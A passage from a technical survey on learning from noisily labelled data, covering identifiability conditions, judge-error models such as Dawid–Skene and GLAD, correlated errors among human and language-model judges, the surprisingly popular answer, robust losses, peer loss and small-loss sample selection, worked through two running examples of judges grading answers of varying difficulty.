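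*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) gives a higher number, 2K − 1 labels per example, without assuming full rank. If we assume only that the rows of T(x) all differ, its Kruskal rank is at least 2, and p labels satisfy Kruskal's condition when 2p ≥ 2K + p − 1, which simplifies to p ≥ 2K − 1. Five labels per example are therefore enough even for the earlier three-class matrix whose last row was the average of the other two. With two classes, both results require three labels.

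### Testing the conditions on hard tasks

Kruskal's theorem requires every class to have positive probability. A single proof doesn't meet this condition, because it is either valid or invalid, so η(x) is 0 or 1. Repeated marks on that proof give only its approval rate, and a rate of 59% could belong to a right answer or a wrong one. Developers therefore have to pool answers that share the same T(x), some right and some wrong. In the running examples, this means collecting three labels for each of many answers of equal difficulty.

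In the symmetric example, this works on easy and moderately difficult tasks, but the amount of data required grows rapidly as d approaches 0.75. At d = 0.7, the flip rate is 0.47 and two judges agree 50.2% of the time, compared with 50% if both guessed at random. Detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 100,000 answers with three labels each. At d = 0.75, the rows of T(x) are identical, so no number of labels is enough.

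Beyond that point, three labels leave two possible values for the flip rate, because the classes can be renamed as described earlier. At d = 0.9 the two values are 0.59 and 0.41. Making the usual assumption that judges do better than chance gives 0.41, but the correct value is 0.59.

Sorting tasks by difficulty can help detect whether the classes have switched. Under the usual assumption, the estimated flip rate rises to 0.50 at d = 0.75 and then falls to 0.41 at d = 0.9. A developer who is confident that judges don't improve on harder tasks could infer the switch from this fall. But both that confidence and the measure of difficulty have to come from a source other than the labels.

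Majority voting needs no estimate of T(x), but it fails on the same tasks:

| d | Flip rate | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 101 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 28% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 63% | 97% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 72% | 99.9% |

Adding judges makes the majority vote more likely to match the answer most judges would give. This makes the result worse on the hardest quarter of tasks, where that answer tends to be wrong.

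The approval example is much more favourable. Its matrix has full rank at every difficulty, and developers can tell the classes apart by assuming only that judges approve right answers more often than wrong ones. At d = 0.9, a majority of nine judges still accepts 71% of wrong answers. A learner that has identified the error rates would accept an answer only if at least eight of the nine approve it, which accepts 6% of wrong answers and rejects 7% of right ones. Repeated labelling can therefore succeed even when most judges approve wrong answers, as long as the judges err independently.

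### One matrix per judge

In practice, judges differ in skill. The standard way to allow for this is a model that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, which gives every judge a separate K × K matrix of error rates and assumes that judges err independently given the true class. An algorithm called expectation-maximization fits it in three steps:

1. Take the majority label of each example as a provisional answer.
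2. Estimate each judge's matrix by comparing that judge's labels with the provisional answers.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each class for every example, and return to step 2 until the estimates stop changing.

The model can detect that one judge approves nearly everything and give those approvals less weight. But each judge's matrix is the same for every example, so the model can't account for difficulty.

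Suppose identical judges label tasks of every difficulty in the symmetric example, and a learner fits the Dawid–Skene model to three labels per task. The judges all make more errors on the same hard tasks, so they agree more often than independent judges with the same average accuracy. The model attributes this extra agreement to skill, so it estimates the flip rate at 0.27, when the true average is 0.35. If half of the answers are right, the model gives a unanimous verdict a 95% chance of being correct, but at d = 0.9 a unanimous verdict is correct only 25% of the time.

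### Adding difficulty to the model

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added difficulty with a model called GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties). In GLAD, judge i labels item j correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢβⱼ)).

The judge's ability, αᵢ, can be positive or negative. A judge with αᵢ = 0 is guessing, and a judge with negative αᵢ tends to give the wrong answer. The item's difficulty is 1/βⱼ, where βⱼ is always positive. Expectation-maximization estimates the abilities, the difficulties and the true labels together.

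GLAD can overrule a majority if the minority consists of better judges. When 20 online workers sorted 160 photographs of smiles into genuine and social ones, GLAD's labels agreed with those of two certified experts on 78% of images, compared with 72% for majority voting. Whitehill and colleagues also simulated 50 judges labelling easy and hard images. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, the Dawid–Skene model 8.4% and majority voting 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad judges as 25 to 1, but the error rates make sense only if it was 1 to 25. Even the bad simulated judges were right on 54% of hard images.

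The simulation reflects a restriction in the model. If α is positive, then as an item gets harder, β falls towards zero and the probability of a correct label falls towards one half, but never below it. GLAD therefore cannot represent competent judges who are usually wrong on an item. Making α negative doesn't help, because the same judges would then usually be wrong on easy items too.

In the symmetric example, GLAD fits up to d = 0.75. At d = 0.9, if 59 of 100 equally able judges give the wrong answer, it treats the item as hard and assigns that answer a probability above 99%. In the approval example it fails earlier, because it assumes that judges are equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Its version for several classes is even more optimistic about judges' accuracy. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that this accuracy still tends to one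 half on the hardest items, although guessing among ten classes would be right only 10% of the time.

The Rasch model, used for standardized tests, would remove the restriction because it subtracts difficulty from ability instead of multiplying, so a competent person can be wrong most of the time on a hard enough item. If skilled judges were wrong on 55% of such items and unskilled ones on 70%, the difference between the groups would indicate the right answer. But this works only if skill on easy items, where the model learns who is skilled, predicts skill on hard ones. In the symmetric example all judges are equally able, so there is no such difference.

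### When only some examples are unusual

Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu (2024; a different Nguyen) take an intermediate approach in *Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers*. They give each judge a single matrix for most examples but allow arbitrary error rates on a minority, the outliers. This cannot work with only one judge, because a flexible network can fit the noisy labels perfectly without treating any example as an outlier.

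Using several judges can reveal outliers. If three judges mark answers right or wrong, each answer can be plotted by its three approval rates, one per judge. When each judge's error rates are constant across answers, every answer lies on a straight line between the point for certainly wrong answers and the point for certainly right ones. An answer that confuses one judge much more than the others lies off the line. The method trains a classifier, the judges' matrices and a correction for each example together, with a penalty that keeps most corrections close to zero.

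Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu prove that, with enough labels, this approach identifies exactly the outliers and recovers the classifier. They count outliers as "occasional" if they make up fewer than half of the examples. Developers must also estimate the number of outliers, although an overestimate only wastes some good examples. Every outlier must lie off the line. One version of the theorem also requires, for each class, a near-anchor point and a judge who almost never mislabels that class. Another replaces these two requirements with the "sufficiently scattered" condition, which for two classes means requiring anchor points.

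The method did well in experiments, with the largest gain on 2,514 photographs in 15 classes, which 100 online workers had labelled with an average error rate of 43%. It classified 93.7% of test images correctly, compared with 81.1% for the best alternative. The images it flagged as outliers were visibly more confusing than the others. However, for every method, the researchers chose whichever naming of the classes gave the highest test accuracy. This requires clean labels, though a few trusted examples per class would normally be enough.

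Errors that rise with difficulty violate the theorem's conditions. They are not occasional, because the error rate changes with every step up in difficulty. In the approval example, e₋ ranges from 0.05 to 0.35 on the easier half of tasks alone, so no single matrix fits most examples. Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu acknowledge that all labels could depend on the example and that this case would need a more sophisticated model.

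The other violation is harder to repair. Suppose most tasks are easy, with both error rates at 0.05, and a few wrong answers have d = 0.9. If all three judges approve these 59% of the time, their approval rates are (0.59, 0.59, 0.59). This point lies on the line from (0.05, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.95, 0.95, 0.95), at the same position as an ordinary answer with a 60% chance of being right. The method can detect tasks that some judges find harder than others do, but not tasks that become harder for all judges at the same rate.

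### Judges who make the same errors

The analysis so far has assumed that an example is equally difficult for all judges, but that they make their errors independently. In the experiment of Wen and colleagues, the people judging programs did not make their errors independently.

An extreme case shows what this does to the three-label method. At d = 0.9 in the approval example, suppose that 59% of wrong answers have a flaw that no judge can see, and the other 41% have a flaw that every judge sees. Each judge still approves wrong answers at a rate of 0.59 and rejects right ones independently at 0.05. If half of the answers are right, the three-label calculation gives these results:

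| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right | 50% | 79% |
| Wrong answers approved | 59% | 0.2% |
| Right answers rejected | 5% | 3% |

The calculation counts wrong answers as right when the judges cannot detect the error, so the judges appear almost perfect. Adding more judges or more answers would not correct this.

AI models can serve as cheap extra judges, but they tend to make the same errors as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company had more errors in common. More accurate models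 did too, even when their companies and architectures differed, so improving the judges may make them less independent.

To see how much a panel loses, let each judge be right with probability p, and let the correlation between any two judges' errors be ρ. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of n judges who are right as

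p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

The average of n votes with pairwise correlation ρ has the same variance as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, a number known as the effective sample size. This number approaches 1/ρ as n grows, so with a correlation of 0.4, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent votes.

Kohli (2026) measured how correlated errors were among nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority label of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors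 were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with 0.02% expected under independence.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of pairs, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The Dawid–Skene model did slightly worse than a simple majority, at 70.7%. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

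Shared difficulty explained little of the shortfall from 94%. Kohli divided the pairs into three levels of human disagreement and let each model have different error rates at each level, which accounted for 7% of the shortfall. Using ten levels accounted for 13.5%. The true share could be higher, because human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty for machines. But a developer who grouped tasks by how hard people find them and fitted a separate matrix to each group would have left most of the dependence in place.

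Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on such tasks, about twice as many as the AI panel. This comparison favours people because the reference answer was the human majority, so an error that most people share would count as correct. The calculation therefore misses the kind of human error that matters most here.

Other types of AI judge show the same pattern. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses AI panels to check labels for online shops, found an average correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of model and prompt. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, although it outperformed each of its members. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another kind of judge, called decision models, even with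 each vendor's higher-tier models. It lists shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but its data could not separate them. If the human raters were at fault, some of the shared "errors" were not model errors.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates the error that remains when a panel of correlated judges grows without limit. In its model, each judge's error depends on a normally distributed score, and these scores are correlated across judges. If each judge is wrong 35% of the time and the scores correlate at 0.4, the majority vote of an unlimited panel is still wrong 27% of the time. A majority vote of three independent judges with the same individual error rate does almost as well, at 28%.

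### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

All of these methods assume that the judges' answers alone contain enough information to find the truth. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) also ask judges to predict how other people will answer. Their method selects the answer that is more popular than the judges predicted, even if most of them reject it. It needs only one question, whereas the Dawid–Skene model and GLAD learn about judges from their answers to many.

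Their main example is the statement that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people accept it, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect to be in the minority. Suppose that 60% of people accept such a statement when it is false and 90% when it is true. People who know these rates but not the truth will predict that between 60% and 90% of people accept it. Because the statement is false, only 60% do, so the correct answer, "no", is more popular than predicted.

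Prelec and colleagues prove that no method using only votes and confidence can always find the correct answer, even with perfectly rational respondents. They give two questions with identical votes and identical confidence but opposite correct answers. For questions with two options, they also prove that the surprisingly popular answer is correct under these assumptions:

- There are very many respondents, whose private evidence is independent given the truth.
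- They all know how likely each kind of evidence is if the statement is true and if it is false.
- They apply Bayes' rule correctly, and vote and predict honestly.
- Not everyone votes for the correct answer.

Under these assumptions, the correct answer gets a larger share of the votes than it would if it were incorrect. Each prediction of its share is a weighted average of these two shares, so the average prediction is lower than the actual share.

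Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, trivia, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for trivia, where most predictions were close to an even split and so gave the method little information. On the 290 items with confidence ratings, it made 24% fewer errors than voting weighted by confidence.

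The artworks are the closest parallel to the approval example. Most expensive works look cheap to most people, because everyone knows that expensive works are rare. The average art professional recognized a $100,000 work as worth more than $30,000 about 30% of the time, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%. In the approval example, judges are biased towards approval, so the share of approvals needed to accept an answer has to rise.

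Whether the method could do this depends on what judges know about their own errors. At d = 0.9, suppose that half of the answers are right and judges predict one another's marks by Bayes' rule. The table compares judges who know that wrong answers get 59% approval with judges who think the figure is 5%, as it is on the easiest tasks:

| | Actual approval | Predicted, if judges know the true rate | Predicted, if judges assume the easy-task rate |
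|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 95% | 80% | 86% |
| Wrong answer | 59% | 74% | 57% |

Judges who know the true rate expect a wrong answer to get more approvals than it does, so the method correctly rejects it. Judges who assume the easy-task rate expect slightly fewer approvals than it gets, so the method accepts it. Judges don't need to know which answers are wrong, but they do need to know how easily a wrong answer can fool people like them. The overconfident freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment probably did not know this.

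The method also fails on the symmetric example when d is above 0.75. Rational judges who knew that they were usually wrong about both right and wrong answers would reverse their marks before voting. Judges who didn't know this would also mispredict the votes, and at d = 0.9 the surprisingly popular answer would be wrong.

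## Robust losses and the selection of trustworthy examples

Unlike most of the methods above, robust losses and selection methods don't estimate the judges' error rates, T. Robust losses change how training scores predictions so that label errors have less effect on which classifier scores best. Selection methods train only on examples whose labels look correct. Both are easy to apply because they need neither anchor points nor several judges per example, but most of these methods assume that the recorded label is more likely to be right than wrong on every example.

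### Losses that sum to a constant

A learning method is noise-tolerant if training on noisy labels gives a classifier as accurate on clean data as one trained on clean labels. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, found that minimizing the 0–1 loss, which counts mistakes, can be noise-tolerant even when error rates depend on the example. But this loss is very hard to minimize because the number of mistakes changes in jumps.

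Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, identified a property of the 0–1 loss that smoother losses can share, and Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, extended it to K classes. A loss L is symmetric if its values over all possible labels sum to a constant,

L(f(x), 1) + L(f(x), 2) + … + L(f(x), K) = C,

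for every example x and every classifier f. (The word has a different meaning here than in "symmetric noise" or "the symmetric example".)

Mean absolute error is symmetric, meaning that its losses for all K possible labels add up to the same total whatever the classifier predicts. If the classifier gives probability p to the recorded label, the loss is 2 − 2p. The K probabilities add up to 1, so the total is 2K − 2. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training neural networks, is −ln p, and its total depends on the prediction. With two classes, the total is 1.39 for an even prediction and 2.41 for a prediction of 90% to 10%, and it grows without limit as the prediction approaches certainty.

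To see why a constant sum helps, suppose that the recorded label of x is wrong with probability ρ(x) and that errors fall evenly on the K − 1 wrong classes. Write L for the loss on the clean label. The losses on the wrong labels then add up to C − L, so the expected loss on the recorded label is

(1 − ρ(x)) L + ρ(x)(C − L)/(K − 1) = [1 − Kρ(x)/(K − 1)] L + Cρ(x)/(K − 1).

The last term does not depend on the classifier, so the noisy risk (the expected loss on noisy labels over all examples) is the clean risk with each example weighted by 1 − Kρ(x)/(K − 1), plus a constant.

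If the noise rate ρ is the same for every example, all the weights are equal, and the classifier that minimizes the noisy risk also minimizes the clean risk. This requires only that ρ be below (K − 1)/K, so with ten classes almost 90% of the labels can be wrong. Experiments on simple images agree with the theory. On MNIST with 60% symmetric noise, Ghosh and colleagues reached 98.0% accuracy with mean absolute error and 58.9% with cross-entropy.

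### What happens when the flip rate varies

In the symmetric example, K is 2 and the weight is 1 − 2(0.05 + 0.6d), or 0.9 − 1.2d. An example at d = 0.5 has a weight of 0.3, a third of that of the easiest examples. The weight is zero at d = 0.75 and −0.18 at d = 0.9. When the weight is negative, the noisy risk falls as the loss on the clean label rises, so training pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer.

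With two classes, the same calculation applies separately to right and wrong answers. In the approval example, right answers have a constant weight of 0.9 and wrong answers a weight of 0.9 − 1.2d. The second weight is negative above d = 0.75, so a flexible classifier learns to accept wrong answers there. It accepts too many ambiguous answers even at lower d. At d = 0.5, right answers count three times as much as wrong ones, so the classifier accepts any answer with more than a 25% chance of being right.

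The tolerance theorem for varying flip rates has two extra conditions. The flip rate ρ(x) must be below (K − 1)/K at every example, so that every weight is positive, and at least one available classifier must have a clean risk of exactly zero. A classifier that fits every example perfectly is the best one under any set of positive weights. If no classifier can do this, fitting some examples better means fitting others worse, and the best classifier depends on the weights.

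Suppose that 20% of tasks have d = 0 and 80% have d = 0.7, with the flip rates of the symmetric example. The learner can use only one feature, such as whether an answer cites a source, which indicates right answers on the easy tasks and wrong answers on the hard ones. With clean labels, it would learn the rule that fits the hard tasks and be wrong 20% of the time. With noisy labels, the easy tasks have a total weight of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the hard tasks 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.048, so the learner adopts the rule that fits the easy tasks and is wrong 80% of the time, even though every flip rate is below one half.

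Ghosh and colleagues also cover the case where the lowest clean risk is a small number ε instead of zero. With two classes, the clean risk after training on noisy labels is at most ε/(1 − 2ρ_max), where ρ_max is the highest flip rate. The bound is 5ε when the highest rate is 40% and about 17ε when it is 47%, and it goes to infinity as the rate approaches one half.

Zero risk is also hard to achieve with smooth losses, which never quite reach zero even on a correct prediction. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the sigmoid loss, a smooth version of the 0–1 loss, can be robust to label noise without zero risk if its curve is steep enough and some classifier makes no mistakes on clean data. Every flip rate must still be below one half.

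### Generalized cross-entropy

Training with mean absolute error is slow and sometimes gives poor results. On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, it reached at most 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, trace this to how much each example contributes to an update. Cross-entropy multiplies an example's contribution by 1/p, where p is the probability the network gives the recorded label, and mean absolute error does not. The factor is 10 when p is 0.1 but only 1.1 when p is 0.9. A low p marks a hard example that needs more attention if the labels are clean, but it may mark a wrong label if they are noisy.

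Zhang and Sabuncu's loss is a compromise between the two:

L_q = (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

Generalized cross-entropy becomes ordinary cross-entropy as q approaches 0, and at q = 1 it is mean absolute error apart from a constant factor. With q = 0.7, the gradient multiplier for p = 0.1 is 2, compared with 10 for cross-entropy. Under uniform noise, the clean risk after training on noisy labels exceeds the lowest possible clean risk by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as q approaches 1. A weaker result covers class-dependent noise if the lowest clean risk is zero and the noise transition matrix T is diagonally dominant. Neither result covers instance-dependent noise.

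A truncated version makes the loss constant whenever p is below a threshold, which Zhang and Sabuncu set at 0.5, so those examples have no effect on the update. With two classes, a threshold of 0.5 excludes every example on which the network disagrees with the judge.

One can work out what a flexible network would learn from unlimited data in the symmetric example. The last three columns of the table give the probability it would assign to the correct answer under each loss:

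| d | Weight under a symmetric loss | Cross-entropy | Generalized, q = 0.7 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | over 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.18 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0 |

All three losses favour the answer that judges record most often at every difficulty. Given enough data, a robust loss therefore does not change which answers the learner accepts. It helps when data is limited by discouraging the network from memorizing individual wrong labels. But it also makes the network more confident, including where most judges are wrong. At d = 0.9, cross-entropy assigns the correct answer a probability of 41%, which at least indicates doubt, while mean absolute error assigns it zero.

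*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for making a non-symmetric loss symmetric. Applied to generalized cross-entropy, it produces a loss that moves smoothly between mean absolute error and a multi-class version of the unhinged loss, which is also symmetric. The paper reports promising results on symmetric, asymmetric and natural noise. However, the weighting formula holds for every symmetric loss, so new ones will still push a flexible classifier away from the correct label when ρ(x) is above (K − 1)/K.

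### Peer loss

Peer loss does change which answers the learner accepts. Liu and Guo (2019), in *Peer Loss Functions*, took the idea from peer prediction, a field that studies how to reward people for honest reports when nobody can check them. For each example, the method draws two others at random and pairs the prediction for the first with the recorded label of the second. It then subtracts the loss on this mismatched pair from the loss on the example:

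peer loss = ℓ(f(x), ỹ) − ℓ(f(x₁), ỹ₂).

The second term measures how well predictions and labels would agree by chance. The table shows what this does in the approval example, with half of the answers right and the 0–1 loss for ℓ:

| Classifier | Disagrees with judges | Would disagree by chance | Peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 35.0% | 35.0% | 0 |
| Follows the majority mark | 18.1% | 46.3% | −0.281 |
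| Always correct | 20.0% | 50.0% | −0.300 |

A learner that minimizes disagreement with the judges chooses the second classifier, which accepts all wrong answers beyond d = 0.75, while a learner that minimizes peer loss chooses the correct classifier.

Liu and Guo prove that, under class-dependent noise, the expected peer loss on noisy labels is 1 − e₊ − e₋ times its value on clean labels, where e₊ and e₋ are the error rates for positive and negative examples. Minimizing peer loss on noisy labels therefore minimizes it on clean labels, and the learner only has to know that the two rates sum to less than 1. On the Splice dataset, with error rates of 20% and 40% and balanced classes, peer loss reached 90% accuracy, compared with 71% for ordinary training and 83% for loss correction with the true error rates.

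Peer loss also requires balanced classes, because it minimizes the sum of the error rates on right and wrong answers rather than the overall share of mistakes. If the classes are unbalanced, its second term needs a weight α, whose ideal value depends on the labels' unknown error rates. Liu and Guo tuned α on held-out noisy labels.

The approval example violates the assumption of class-dependent noise, so that assumption can't explain its good result. With the 0–1 loss, a flexible classifier accepts an answer if its approval rate is above the overall approval rate, which is 0.65. Right answers have an approval rate of 0.95 and wrong answers at most 0.65, so this cut-off only just separates them. If the average difficulty were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the cut-off would be 0.59, and the learner would accept wrong answers at difficulties above d = 0.9.

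Drawing the random partners from tasks of similar difficulty would make this much safer. Within a narrow band of difficulty, the noise is nearly class-dependent, and at d = 0.9 the cut-off becomes 0.77, which lies between the approval rates of wrong and right answers (0.59 and 0.95). Developers would need to sort tasks by how hard they are for people, but they would not need to know any error rates. The classifier would also have to tell right answers from wrong ones at that difficulty. This would not help in the symmetric example, because the approval rate is 50% in every band and the cut-off stays at one half.

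### The sample sieve

CORES (Confidence Regularized Sample Sieve) develops peer loss into a way of removing wrong labels. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, replace the randomly drawn pair with an average. From the cross-entropy on each example, they subtract β times the average loss that the same prediction would have on labels drawn at their overall frequencies. This term rewards confident predictions, which works against fitting noise, because networks tend to become less confident as they fit wrong labels. Training alternates between two steps:

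1. Train the network for a while on the examples that remain, using the adjusted loss.
2. Go through all examples again, and keep those whose recorded label has a lower loss than the average over all possible labels.

With two classes, the second step keeps an example only if the network gives its recorded label a probability above one half. Cheng and colleagues prove that the sieve never removes a correct label if the network's prediction for that example is better than a random guess. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, it separates correct and wrong labels perfectly, provided that:

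- the clean label of every example is certain,
- T(x) is diagonally dominant at every x, and
- β lies between two limits that depend on the error rates.

The second condition fails beyond d = 0.75 in both running examples, but the consequences differ. For two classes, the adjusted loss moves the cut-off for accepting an answer to 1/2 + β(a − 1/2), where a is the overall approval rate. In the approval example, a is 0.65, so any β between 1 and 3 gives a cut-off between 0.65 and 0.95. The learner then accepts only right answers, and the sieve removes the mistaken approvals. In the symmetric example, a is 0.5, so β has no effect. At d = 0.9 the network learns the wrong answer, and the sieve then removes the 41% of labels that are correct and keeps the rest.

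Choosing β is risky when the error rates are unknown. Suppose that 80% of answers are right, and that judges err on 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The approval rate is then 0.77, so β = 2 puts the cut-off at 1.04, and the learner rejects everything. Cheng and colleagues suggest values of β based on the number of classes, but acknowledge that no suitable value may exist if some examples are extremely noisy.

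### Correcting peer loss for uneven noise

Zhu, Liu and Liu (2020), in *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, start from the problem that peer loss weights each group of examples by 1 − e₊ − e₋, so groups with higher error rates count for less. They warn against dropping the noisier groups, because confusing examples are often critical for accurate predictions.

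With balanced classes, they prove that the classifier learned with plain peer loss is wrong on at most a share

2(ε₊ + ε₋)/(1 − e₊ − e₋)

of examples. Here e₊ and e₋ are average error rates, and ε₊ and ε₋ are the average distances of the individual rates from them. In the approval example, ε₋ is 0.15 and ε₊ is zero, so the bound is 0.3/0.6 = 50%, no better than guessing. In the symmetric example it is 200%.

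Covariance-assisted learning (CAL) subtracts two terms from the loss that measure how error rates vary together with the classifier's predictions and mistakes. If these terms are exact, the remaining problem is equivalent to one with class-dependent noise, which peer loss can handle. Computing them requires the true classes, so CAL uses the CORES sieve to build a substitute dataset, keeping labels with a low adjusted loss and replacing the others with the network's own predictions.

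The guarantee then depends on how accurate the substitute's labels are. If a share τ of them is correct, the bound is multiplied by 2(1 − τ). In the approval example, a substitute that follows the majority mark mislabels wrong answers beyond d = 0.75, which are 12.5% of all answers. The bound on the classifier's error is then also 12.5%, so the theory does not guarantee that the classifier will be more accurate than the substitute labels.

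On CIFAR-10 with 60% artificial instance-dependent noise, CAL reached 79.8%, compared with 74.5% for peer loss and 59.8% for ordinary training. These are the highest test accuracies during training, which can't be identified without clean test labels. The noise came from Xia and colleagues' procedure, in which the image does not affect how likely an error is, so the result is little evidence of how the methods handle errors that increase with difficulty. On Clothing1M, CAL reached 74.2% and CORES 73.2%, both below Patrini and colleagues' network trained on the curated labels alone.

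### Selecting examples with small losses

A simpler approach is to trust the labels that a network finds easy to fit. Neural networks tend to learn clean, easy patterns first and memorize wrong labels later, so early in training a wrong label usually has a high loss. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, use this with two networks trained side by side:

1. In each small batch of data, each network picks the examples on which its loss is lowest.
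2. Each network then updates itself on the examples that the other one picked.
3. The share of examples picked starts at 100% and falls within ten passes through the data to 1 minus the noise rate, which the method assumes is known.

The exchange matters because a network trained on its own selection would reinforce its mistakes. On MNIST, with 45% of the examples in each class mislabelled as one specific other class, co-teaching reached 87.6% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for ordinary training. Han and colleagues note that learning would be impossible without further assumptions if more than half of each class were mislabelled this way.

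*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) keeps the rejected examples but discards their labels. It fits two bell curves to the losses of all examples, one for correct labels and one for wrong labels, and uses them to calculate how likely each label is to be correct. It then trains on the trusted examples with their labels and on the rest as unlabelled data. Here, too, two networks exchange their selections. *SemiNLL* (2020) points out that DivideMix divides the data only once per pass, so mistakes accumulate until the next division, and proposes dividing each small batch instead.

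A high loss can also mean that an example is hard. Suppose a network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 on an easy task but only 0.4 on a hard one. If both tasks are labeled correctly, the loss is 0.05 on the easy example and 0.92 on the hard one. Strict selection drops the hard example, so the network has no chance to learn from it and the example's loss remains high in the next round.

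The more serious failure occurs after the network has learned the judges' habits. Suppose its predictions match the judges' approval rates in the symmetric example, where 35% of labels are wrong, and it keeps the 65% of labels with the lowest losses:

| Tasks | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| d below 0.71 | kept | removed |
| d from 0.71 to 0.79 | removed | removed |
| d above 0.79 | removed | kept |

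Selection lowers the share of wrong labels from 35% to 19%, but every label that remains on the hardest fifth of tasks is wrong. Judges had labelled between 35% and 48% of these answers correctly. In the approval example, 20% of labels are wrong and the network keeps 80% of all labels. The share of wrong labels then falls to 8%, with the same thresholds for wrong answers. Beyond d = 0.79, every wrong answer that remains has the label "right". A check of labels sampled from the whole selected set would show an improvement and could easily miss the failure on hard tasks.

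Cheng and colleagues found that small-loss selection worked well only when the noise did not depend on the example. On CIFAR-10 with 60% instance-dependent noise, ordinary training reached 44.6% accuracy, compared with 34.6% for co-teaching and 32.9% for generalized cross-entropy. CORES reached 79.7%, and 85.5% when it also used the examples it had removed, without their labels. But Zhu and colleagues, whose team shared several members with Cheng's, report 62.5% for co-teaching at the same nominal noise level, so the size of the gap between co-teaching and CORES is uncertain.

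### Human errors are harder to spot

Selecting examples by loss depends on wrong labels having a higher loss than correct ones, and the wrong labels that people produce often do not. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) compared artificial and human errors in 1,827 tweets. Experts had labelled every word with its part of speech, and crowdworkers had later labelled the same words. The researchers replaced up to 20% of the expert labels with errors that were either generated at random or taken from the crowdworkers, and trained a language model on each version.

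When the errors were uniform or class-dependent, the model's accuracy on clean test labels stayed high even at the highest noise levels. With the more challenging kinds of human error, accuracy fell steadily as noise increased. Human errors are related to the text, so the model could learn them as part of the task. Its accuracy on test labels with the same kind of errors appeared to rise, so a developer without clean labels would have seen an improvement.

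The two kinds of noise differ because artificial errors had high losses that set them apart from correct labels, while the losses of human errors overlapped heavily with those of correct labels. Real errors that crowdworkers confirmed in a collection of film reviews showed the same overlap. One would expect this if people make mistakes on examples where the wrong label is plausible.

Small-loss methods are still useful for finding labels to recheck. Chong and colleagues ranked examples by the loss of a pre-trained language model that had not trained on those labels, which found errors more reliably than more complicated methods did. A person then reviewed the suspicious labels, so a correct label flagged on a hard example took some time to check but stayed in the data. This safeguard only works if the reviewer can recognize the right answer, and the ranking will miss errors that the model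 has learned to reproduce.

It is also unclear how much robust training adds when the features are good. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) ignored the noise and fitted a simple linear classifier to features learned without labels. This achieved the best results at the time on CIFAR-N, the images with human label errors described earlier.

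## What any learner can recover from noisy labels alone

The linear classifier that did so well on CIFAR-N makes no allowance for label errors. Zhu and colleagues, who trained it, explain in the same 2024 paper when ignoring these errors works. They prove that, unless a developer knows more about the errors, no method that learns from noisy labels can do much better than one that treats the labels as clean. All such methods are limited by the share of examples whose most likely recorded label differs from their most likely true class.

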